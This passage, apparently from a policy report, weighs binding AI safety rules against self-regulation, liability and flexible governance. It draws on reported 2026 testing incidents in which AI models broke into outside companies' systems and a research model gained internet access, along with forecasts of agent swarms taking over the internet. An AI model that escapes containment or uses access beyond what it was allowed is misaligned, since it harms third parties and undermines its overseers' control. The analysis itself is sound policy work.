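Barkett and colleagues treat the 737 MAX as the clearest illustration of why self-regulation fails, but the case also shows how binding rules can fail. Boeing needed the approval of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on the agency's behalf, and FAA managers overruled concerns raised by their own engineers. An AI testing law could fail in the same way if officials relied on the developer's own results. Barkett and colleagues therefore doubt that extra compliance requirements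 alone will be enough. They recommend evaluators who don't depend on the developer for access or money, and safety staff who can halt a release without the approval of the managers responsible for shipping it.

### Late disclosure

Irregular told the developers about its tests in late July, but the public learned of the breaches one company at a time over seven weeks. Google confirmed its incidents only after The Wall Street Journal reported them. By Irregular's account, Google learned of the May breaches in late July, so it kept quiet for about seven weeks, not "for months" as TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) alleges. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach quickly, but when executives at other AI companies demanded details, it promised a technical report without giving a date, as Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July. The technical report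 appeared on 26 August.

The delay matters because without OpenAI's public disclosure, Anthropic would not have found its own breaches or been able to warn organisations that did not know anyone had entered their systems. This is unusually direct evidence that disclosing one accident can uncover others.

A legal deadline might speed this up if it covered the right events. Illinois's 72-hour duty, for example, would help only if "critical safety incidents" include breaches in which nobody is hurt. A company also can't report what it hasn't noticed. Google's models entered the outside systems in May, about two months before Irregular told Google, so a reporting duty works much better alongside a duty to monitor tests.

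### Competitive pressure

Competition can make each of these failures more likely. A company that expects a rival to release a model next month has a reason to shorten its tests, resume them after only a partial repair, or put off building better monitoring. Hendrycks and colleagues stressed that companies may do this even when it is in nobody's interest.

No published investigation shows that a rival's plans caused a particular lapse in 2026. OpenAI reports that its response to the breach brought significant costs and delays to its frontier research, which might tempt a company to do less. But OpenAI accepted those delays without waiting for its competitors to do the same. Customers can also push companies towards caution. The industry analyst Patrick Moorhead told Osmonbekov that the incidents had eroded trust in frontier models and that buyers were giving more weight to security when choosing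 a supplier.

### What the pathways mean for the objections

The claim that others will build the technology anyway is strongest against rules aimed at misuse. If an attacker can download a comparable foreign model, restricting an American one may only delay the attacker. The claim is much weaker against rules on how a company runs its own tests. If better isolation had kept OpenAI's models out of Hugging Face, Hugging Face would have benefited no matter what Moonshot AI or DeepSeek did. In the break-even test, that harm is part of h, and a rule can reduce it without cooperation from abroad.

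The rule would not reach a foreign developer, which could have the same accident once its models had comparable abilities. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to reach that level soon. The rule would still prevent the domestic accident, but preventing it in one country would be worth less if the danger were a single irreversible catastrophe. A rule on developers also doesn't automatically cover a contractor like Irregular or a government tester like AISI, though it could make developers responsible for checking the outside companies that test their models. Anthropic now sets requirements for partners that run its unreleased models without safeguards against hacking.

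Theft connects the two kinds of harm. If someone steals a model's weights from a regulated company and misuses them abroad, the rule can't reach the misuse, but the company's security could have prevented it.

In the table, security rules are duties to protect model weights and isolate tests.

| Pathway | Where it originates | Testing | Security | Incident reporting | Pace limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
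| Misuse of a covered developer's model | With users or thieves anywhere | Can find weak safeguards before release | Can prevent theft of the weights | Can warn likely targets | Can give defenders time to prepare |
| Misuse of a foreign open model | With a developer and users outside the rule | No effect, unless the rule also binds the foreign developer | Helps only if the model relies on stolen technology | Can help defenders prepare | Little direct effect |
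| Loss of control at a covered developer | Inside the company or at its outside testers | Can reveal reckless behaviour, but the test itself can go wrong | Can contain the model and limit damage | Can prompt other companies to check their own records | Can give the company time to fix faults |
| Organisational failure at a covered developer | In the company's management and habits | Helps if the testers are independent | Can require controls that managers would otherwise neglect | Can get warnings to people outside the company | Can ease deadlines but does not change habits |
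| Competitive pressure | Between companies and between states | Can stop covered rivals from skipping the same tests | Can stop covered rivals from saving money on protection | Can expose companies that cut corners | Can slow covered rivals together, but not those outside the rule |

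## Testing the claim that binding rules are unnecessary

A rule on testing or security helps only if there is harm to reduce and developers would not have prevented it anyway. People who call binding rules unnecessary deny one of these conditions, for different reasons. Some think the risks are overstated. They argue that the predicted catastrophes are speculative and the damage so far is slight, so laws based on forecasts will burden a useful industry for nothing. Others accept the risks but think companies already have enough reason to be careful, because a developer that has an accident loses customers, staff and reputation, and because developers understand their models better than any official. Others rely on the courts. They argue that victims can sue if an AI product injures them and prosecutors can charge anyone who uses it to commit a crime, so existing law already punishes carelessness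 without specifying how engineers must work.

David Sacks has used all of these arguments, but each needs different evidence.

### Overstated risks

In September 2026, Sacks said of public fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic," according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Days earlier, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned, saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

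Whether people are panicking is weak evidence of how large the danger is. Sacks was more specific in an earlier interview with Fox Business, where he said there was "very little evidence" of an imminent catastrophe but that he was open to evidence. In the same interview he described Anthropic's Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon". Someone who believes that can't think the expected harm is close to zero, so he is disputing the larger claims.

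Sceptics' best evidence comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but not AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) running. Nobody told the participants which methods or materials to use.

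Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. The models often supplied wrong DNA sequences, and participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. So models that outperformed experts on written tests did not give beginners the skills of a virologist, and people who had inferred a large danger from those tests were probably overconfident.

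The trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The group with AI did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling the tasks suggested that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, though the plausible range ran from a modest decrease to a 2.6-fold increase.

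The trial also doesn't show how much later models would help. Participants mainly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 series. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in the trial's last weeks. All these models are more than a year old, and the companies have since released much stronger ones. A trained biologist, who could spot a model's mistakes, might also have gained more than a beginner. On the other hand, the organisers supplied a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial has no bearing on loss of control, for which the relevant evidence is the 2026 test incidents.

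People who think the danger is large should also provide evidence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, concedes that the Hugging Face breach hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. But writing in September 2026, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet, at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. If no AI system is close to being able to do this by September 2027, he will have overestimated the speed of progress.

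A sceptic who wins this argument still has not shown that every rule is unnecessary. A disclosure law costs little, so it passes the break-even test if it prevents a little harm, whereas an approval system passes only if the danger is much larger.

### Promises and pauses

Amodei also gives one of the better accounts of why companies might behave well without a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety for staff, customers and good publicity. When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. But Amodei doesn't think this is enough, and the same essay outlines legislation.

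Companies' record on earlier promises gives some idea of how strong these incentives are. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed up to eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. For the security of model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

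A zero means that a company had disclosed nothing that earned a point, so some of the 11 may protect their weights well without saying so. But the public can't rely on a promise that nobody outside the company can check, and a failure of weight security would do more than any other failure to put a dangerous model beyond the reach of any rule.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the French non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent.

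Those criteria require much more than the Seoul text did, so 35 per cent is not the share of promises kept. The scores also measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. The study also found that a company that copied the best practices already in the 12 frameworks would have scored 52 per cent, so most companies had left out measures that a competitor thought practical enough to adopt.

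Companies can also change their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out its safeguards against severe risks, so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection. It said it would first check that relaxing them did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and would announce the change. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, as TIME reported in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Anthropic said this was partly because stopping alone would not help if competitors carried on.

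Both revisions openly refer to competitors. By Barkett and colleagues' test, that looks more like slipping standards than learning, though Anthropic could reply that it had learned that such promises don't work unless others make them too.

The White House accord is too recent to judge. After the deadline of 31 January 2027, anyone should be able to check whether the companies have the promised safety teams, auditors and minimum standards in place. It will take longer to learn whether the audits find anything and whether companies act on the findings.

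Companies did show restraint in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that fell short of its standards in alignment tests. OpenAI put off selling shares to the public while it worked on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic, though no incident had prompted it, had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also suspended general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

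These decisions cost money and no law required them, so they are good evidence against the view that competition always overrides safety. They also lower the value of r, the share of harm that a rule would remove, because a law requiring a pause after a containment failure would have added little to what OpenAI did in September. Such a law would matter more for a company that would otherwise have carried on.

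But a pause by one company may gain very little time. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's six-week delay. Its median estimate was that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. The exact figure deserves little trust because it comes from a forecasting model, but a small effect is plausible, since Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its rivals' work continue during the delay. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it for its stated purpose of making its own model safer.

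### Slowing down without permission

When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, he asked the government to help companies coordinate. Sacks replied that the easiest way for the companies to avoid building superintelligence was "to agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He said they should slow down if they wished, but stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel". In a Bloomberg interview relayed in Chinese by 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), he said that making products safe was a basic obligation, not something to trade for exemptions. He also described the industry as a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic. If he is right, his argument is stronger, because each company would have only one close rival to worry about.

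Sacks is right that much safety work does not require binding rules. A company can isolate its tests from the internet and monitor them without getting anyone's permission or losing much of its lead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, likewise said his company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News.

The argument is weaker on the pace of development. In July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Staff who work under these pressures evidently doubted that their employers would slow down on their own.

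Whether they are right depends on what each company would do if it knew its rival was waiting. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. If each would still speed up once the other had slowed, both will race, and only an outside constraint can stop them. If each would be willing to wait as long as the other did, they need only reliable information about each other, which independent evaluators inside the companies could supply, and Sacks's advice could work. Anthropic's unilateral delay is some evidence for the second case, while its decision in February to drop its old promise, partly because of competitors, is evidence against it.

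Antitrust law limits companies' ability to solve the problem by agreement. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the case relies largely on Amodei's essay and the other company heads' public replies the same day. US law forbids competitors to agree on restraint but allows them to reach the same decision separately, so the plaintiffs will have to show that the exchange amounted to an agreement. Even if they fail, the case gives company lawyers a reason to discourage such exchanges.

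A safety motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that it could forbid competitive bidding because price competition would lead to unsafe work. An antitrust expert cites this case in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of anonymous responses gathered by the business lobby. Most of the experts opposed a special exemption for AI companies but thought that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. Still, companies may have more freedom than they suppose. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that several existing routes allow collective safety work.

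Some opponents of an antitrust exemption doubt the companies' motives. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. From the other side of politics, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, since a joint slowdown could protect the leading companies' profits as well as the public. It is a good reason to refuse an exemption that lets the companies write the terms, but a weaker reason to oppose a rule that a legislature writes.

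A binding rule avoids the antitrust problem because companies that obey the same law have not made a deal with each other. Even the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). One of the Chamber's experts went further and recommended regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had already shown that their incentives do not make frontier AI safe.

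This reply to Sacks applies only to measures that put a company at a disadvantage if it acts alone, so it can't justify a rule requiring cheap precautions, such as isolating a test properly. Supporters of such a rule have to point instead to the several companies that failed to take those precautions until after their models had broken into someone else's systems.

### Liability instead of rules

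Liability deters by making whoever causes harm pay for it. A developer that expects to lose a lawsuit has a reason to prevent the accident, and it can choose the cheapest effective way to do it. Nobody has to write technical requirements that may soon be out of date. Sacks relies on this when he says that new regulation is unnecessary because developers would be held "liable" for problems, as Rozen (2026) reported in *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by ‘fear-mongering playbook’*. He has also agreed with Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that AI companies could face civil or even criminal cases over unsafe products.

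Sacks also fears that a government approval process would supersede product liability. There is precedent for this in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), where the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device barred an injured patient's claims under state law. But a year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it allowed a patient to sue a drug maker even though regulators had approved the drug's label. Only the device statute expressly overrode state requirements, so Congress could create an approval system for AI and leave the right to sue intact.

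The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better when companies know much more about their risks than regulators do, while regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause or might never be sued for it. All of these conditions apply to frontier AI, which makes the choice hard.

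In an invented example, a precaution costs $1 billion and halves the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. On average it saves society $5 billion, so it is well worth having. But a company with $100 billion in assets can't pay more than $100 billion. If victims also have only an even chance of proving their case, the precaution reduces the company's expected payments by 0.005 × 0.5 × $100 billion, which is $250 million. A company that considered only its liability would not spend $1 billion to save $250 million. Liability would work much better for an accident costing $50 million, because the company could pay in full. Insurance could increase the money available for victims, but a law that forced developers to buy enough of it would itself be a binding rule.

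Proof is another obstacle. Victims can't sue over harm they don't know about, and some victims of the 2026 test incidents had noticed nothing. Tracing an attack to a developer is even harder if the attacker combined several models or used one that anyone can download. Criminal law deals well with a hacker who uses AI to break into a bank, but the main US computer crime statute is aimed at people who intentionally access a system without permission, and nobody at the AI companies intended the break-ins of 2026.

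Europe is making liability easier to prove. From 9 December 2026, its new product liability rules treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims do not have to prove negligence. Courts may also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. The EU has these rules as well as the AI Act, although Constantin presents Europe as having made the choice that Sacks recommends. The liability rules also compensate only individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use them to recover its losses.

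Some harms are too large for liability to compensate adequately. Money can't restore the lives lost in a pandemic, and a catastrophe that destroyed the developer along with its victims would leave nobody to pay. Liability could then work only by making developers fear a judgment that a court might never deliver. Legal scholar Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a disaster, courts should award extra damages for the larger risk the developer took. This might deter developers much more effectively, but it would require a change in the law, so it does not support the claim that existing liability is enough.

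Sacks accepts some new rules. According to 凤凰网, he told Bloomberg that national standards for transparency and auditing were a good idea as long as the auditors were truly independent. This fits his reliance on the courts better than opposing all regulation would, because victims can hold a developer liable only if they can find out what it did.

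## Testing the claim that law is too slow and rigid for AI

Someone can accept that AI is dangerous, and that companies and courts won't deal with the danger by themselves, yet still think binding rules are the wrong tool for a technology that changes every few months. In the break-even test, this flexibility objection says that r, the share of harm a rule removes, starts small or shrinks as the rule ages. It combines four separate mechanisms:

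- Legislatures move more slowly than the technology.
- Regulators know less than the companies they regulate.
- An early rule fixes on the wrong measure of danger.
- A rule that prescribes a safety method can shut out better ones.

Slow lawmaking, regulators' lack of expertise, and statutes that specify the wrong measure need different remedies. Passing laws faster doesn't help a regulator understand the models, and a regulator who does understand them still can't change what the statute measures.

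### Slow lawmaking and missing knowledge

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in 2021, and the last of its provisions will apply in August 2028. The original proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that Parliament and the member states' governments added one during the negotiations. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while they were still negotiating. The slow process helped here, though only by luck, because a quicker one might have produced a law that ignored the most important AI products of the decade.

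Narrow laws can pass much faster than general ones. In early 2025 the US Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which targets intimate images published without consent, although it could not agree on a general AI law. The Stimson Center's *AI Regulation* concludes that a patchwork of flexible, regularly updated rules may suit AI better than one comprehensive statute, and that waiting for such a statute leaves people unprotected. Wanting flexible rules can therefore be a reason to regulate sooner.

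Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws the opposite conclusion. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that legislators can't gather the scattered, changing knowledge that a good rule needs. If they legislate anyway, they may lock in early designs and favour the largest companies, which have the most influence over the drafting. The rules then become hard to update because the procedure for changing them is laborious, a problem legal scholars call ossification. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that a US agency ordinarily has to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and send significant rules to the White House for review. Dickinson fears that agencies will avoid this work by issuing informal guidance, which gets less public scrutiny.

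He would rather rely on general law, such as negligence, contract and fraud, and thinks legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general". General law does adapt without new statutes. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that courts update law through interpretation, as legislatures do through amendment, but that legal responses still tend to come after the event. Relying on courts for frontier AI also means accepting the limits of liability, above all that a developer can't pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

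Dickinson's history includes panics over the printing press, magazines and lifts. These are good evidence that people overreact to new technology, but they can't show how often. Governments made the opposite mistake with leaded petrol and asbestos, taking decades to act on a known danger.

The argument that regulators know too little is strong against rules that tell engineers how to build a model, but much weaker against a duty to disclose, which gives regulators some of the missing knowledge. Companies do not always have that knowledge either. OpenAI's leaders, for example, did not grasp what their own staff had noticed before the Hugging Face breach.

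### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem with controlling any new technology. When the technology is new, it is easy to change, but its effects are hard to foresee. By the time the effects are plain, people and businesses depend on it so heavily that changing it is slow and expensive. *The Moral Check* (2026) applies both halves of this dilemma to AI.

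The early half of the dilemma supports waiting and the late half supports acting, so the dilemma alone does not settle whether to regulate now. That depends on how much a government would learn by waiting and how much harder control would become in the meantime. Some early decisions are easy to reverse, such as a reporting duty, which a legislature can repeal. Releasing a model's weights is irreversible once thousands of people have copied them.

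Controlling AI could become impossible as well as expensive. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. As long as dangerous models need huge data centres, governments can find the few places that train them. If a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train one, rules based on computing power would probably stop working. The estimates vary too widely to predict when that might happen, if it does.

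### Measures and methods that go out of date

The same trend undermines the compute threshold. At the low estimate, a model that needs 10^26 operations to train today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, a ninth as many. At the high estimate, it would need 2.8 × 10^22, less than a three-thousandth as many. A threshold that stayed at 10^26 would miss the later, equally capable model.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, had a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses the bill to show how quickly such a threshold can become outdated. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI introduced o1, a model whose answers improved when it spent longer "thinking", which uses computing power after training rather than during it. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier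 models at coding and mathematics, but the bill almost certainly would not have covered it.

Training is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computation it uses to generate artificial training data or to restart a failed run, and what happens once models keep learning after release. If one model is capable enough to find a more efficient design for the next, the new model might fall below the threshold as a result. Legislators could answer each of these questions, but states might answer them differently, and companies would have an incentive to stay just below the threshold.

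A fixed threshold can also cover too much. As companies train larger models, more models cross the threshold, including many that are no longer near the frontier. Whether this is a fault depends on the type of danger. A model that can help a terrorist make a virus stays dangerous after better models appear, but if a model is risky mainly because nobody has experience with its abilities, the risk falls over time.

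Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover companies instead of models, for example those that spend more than a set amount on AI research each year. California and New York already use a similar trigger, annual revenue. A company-based trigger avoids counting the operations used to train a model, but it misses a small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply, which becomes more likely as training gets more efficient. A revenue test can also miss a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet. These flaws are a reason to change the trigger, as New York did before its law took effect, but the duties it activates may still be sound.

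Prescribed methods can go wrong in a similar way. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that Anthropic has seen this several times in its own voluntary policies. He writes that when safety requirements are a fixed list, those that matter very little can easily take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. The percentage is illustrative, but the testimony is useful because Anthropic wrote the policies itself and knew its own models, so a regulator would probably have done no better.

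Amodei adds that a company can change a voluntary policy much more easily than a legislature can change a law. This helps when a requirement is useless, but it also lets a company drop a requirement that is merely inconvenient.

### Rules that don't fit the harm

Even an up-to-date rule can fail to achieve its purpose. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues describe two ways this happens. In a regulatory mismatch, complying with the rule does little to reduce the harm that prompted it. In a value conflict, the rule serves one public goal at the expense of another.

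Their main example of mismatch is biological weapons. In 2010 the creation of a cell with a computer-designed genome led to a congressional hearing and fears that amateurs would make new pathogens at home. The predicted disasters did not happen, and a later study found that most amateur biologists were still learning the basics. Guha and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2023, when MIT researchers reported that students with no scientific training had used chatbots to identify potential pandemic viruses and ways of making them. Guha and colleagues found that browsing Wikipedia gave substantially similar pointers. If so, restricting language models would do little to stop an attacker, and governments might do better to control the laboratories and suppliers an attacker would need.

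In the trial by Hong and colleagues, AI gave beginners no clear advantage in the laboratory. That result fits this argument, although the trial tested models from 2025. The argument doesn't apply to the break-ins of 2026, because a rule on testing would have addressed them at their source. Opponents therefore have to show the mismatch for each harm separately.

Privacy and fairness can conflict. To find out whether a hiring system discriminates against disabled people, a company may need health data that privacy law prohibits it from using. The EU addressed this conflict in 2026 by allowing more companies to process sensitive data to detect bias, subject to strict safeguards. Frontier safety involves conflicts too. Giving more outside testers access to a model improves independent checks but creates more opportunities to steal it. Legislators can't remove such conflicts by drafting more carefully,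 so they have to say which goal comes first.

Guha and colleagues also ask whether anyone could carry out a proposed rule. When they wrote, no US agency had the staff or resources to audit AI systems, and they warned that private auditors might not be independent. They recommend starting with measures that reveal emerging risks, such as reporting of harmful incidents, and working out how to supervise private audits. This advice counts against a hastily built licensing system and in favour of something close to the laws in California and Illinois.

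### Principles instead of detailed rules

Lawmakers can keep a law from going out of date by stating the goal and leaving the method open. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a principle, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, with a rule that developers must test for dangerous abilities using a particular protocol. Developers can satisfy the principle in new ways as methods improve. The rule is easier to enforce and specifies exactly what they must do, but it goes out of date and encourages box-ticking.

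They recommend starting mostly with principles, with regulators and outside experts watching closely how developers apply them, and moving towards detailed rules over time. This advice rests on seven assumptions:

- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still immature.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
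- Regulators have little expertise or access to information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Where an assumption fails, a detailed rule may be better. After the incidents of 2026, for example, the case for monitoring hacking tests is mature enough that a legislature could require monitoring outright. The last assumption is reasonable for a company with billions in revenue but much less so for a start-up.

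Judging whether a company has met a principle takes skilled staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for the EU's new powers over frontier developers had 36 people when those powers took effect. With so few staff, the regulator may accept whatever the companies say, which would make a flexible duty work like a voluntary commitment.

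A more basic objection is that vague duties give officials too much discretion. If a law forbids "unreasonable risk", an official decides afterwards what was unreasonable, and may be harsher on a company that has offended the government. Dickinson warns of such selective enforcement and uses the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as a case study. Congress passed that act in 1986, and courts disagreed for years about when someone with permission to use a computer "exceeds authorized access", until the Supreme Court adopted a narrow reading in 2021.

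Legislators can limit this discretion. Amodei proposes letting the government block a model only for cyber, biological or loss-of-control risks, or for automated AI research that could accelerate them, and he calls for protection against political favouritism. A duty to give reasons and a right to appeal would also help, though both would slow decisions. US officials blocked Mythos in June 2026 without any such statute, so a law with a defined standard could leave them less discretion than they have now. Negligence law, Dickinson's preferred alternative, is also vague, since it requires "reasonable care" and leaves a jury to decide what that meant.

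Someone who rejects detailed rules as too rigid and general duties as too vague has ruled out almost every way of writing a law. Both complaints can be sincere, because making a law less rigid usually makes it vaguer. But an opponent who makes both should be able to suggest wording they would accept, or admit that they object to any regulation.

### Delegation, review and expiry

Legislatures can also pass a short law and let another body fill in the details. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the EU AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold through a delegated act, without a full new vote in Parliament. Delegation saves time only if the body acts promptly. A US agency would face the comment and review procedure that Dickinson complains about. Exceptions for military and foreign affairs could let it skip some of these steps, but then outsiders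 would have less chance to catch mistakes.

Scheduled review makes legislators reconsider a law after a set time, and can lead to stricter rules as well as looser ones. The AI Act requires regular review of its list of banned practices, and in 2026 the EU added AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. Those bans have applied since 2 December. But each review gives lobbyists another opportunity, and companies may hesitate to invest in complying with a rule that could soon change.

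An expiry date goes further, because the rule ends unless the legislature renews it. This removes useless rules that nobody would get around to repealing, but it also lets opponents end a useful rule by blocking the renewal vote. The US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, for instance, lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. With Congress at an impasse over AI, an expiry date on a federal safety law would favour those who wanted no law. A legislature could reduce this problem by letting only the technical details expire, such as a threshold or a test protocol, and keeping the general duty in force.

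### Regulatory markets

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, propose a different way for law to keep up with AI. The government would set the outcomes it wants and license several private regulators, and each AI company would have to hire one of them. The private regulators would work out how to achieve the outcomes, could impose requirements on the companies, and would compete with each other on cost and efficiency. The government would check their results and could suspend or revoke their licences. Unlike self-regulation, this approach has the government set the goals, and companies can't opt out.

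Private regulators could pay for engineers and build their own monitoring technology, possibly using AI, which public agencies struggle to do. A government would also need to watch only a handful of regulators. Amodei's 2026 proposal lists two options, this model and testing by a government agency. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI when he and Hadfield wrote the paper, later co-founded Anthropic.

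Clark and Hadfield acknowledge that private regulators want customers, so they may be lenient with the companies that pay them. Credit-rating agencies did something like this before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top ratings to mortgage investments that later collapsed. Clark and Hadfield also discuss the Boeing 737 MAX as a failure of shared public and private oversight, and point to medical devices and British legal services as more hopeful examples. If only two or three companies develop a type of AI, there may also be too little work for several regulators to compete. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier.

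Clark and Hadfield's model also needs the government to be able to measure how well private regulators perform. In their example of self-driving cars, it can count crashes and drop a regulator if the cars it oversees crash too often. The worst AI risks are catastrophes that have not yet happened, so the government would have no similar count and could not easily tell a good regulator from a lucky one. It would have to rely on indirect measures, such as how quickly regulators find faults that government testers have planted, and those measures can also go out of date.

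### How the EU changed its timetable

The EU has already had to revise the AI Act. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products like lifts and medical devices. European standards bodies were supposed to supply the details in technical standards, but they missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

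The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The reasons it gives are missing standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. It also weakened companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, so that they now only have to support staff in learning about it. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the member states' governments followed on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

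So the EU can change a major law quickly under pressure. The Commission had proposed the amendment about eight months earlier, in November 2025. That is fast for legislation but slow compared with AI, since open models took only four to seven months to match the hacking ability of closed ones. Most of the changes were also delays. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels only bought time. A supporter of the Act could be just as disappointed, because people who apply for jobs through AI systems must wait another 16 months for the promised protection.

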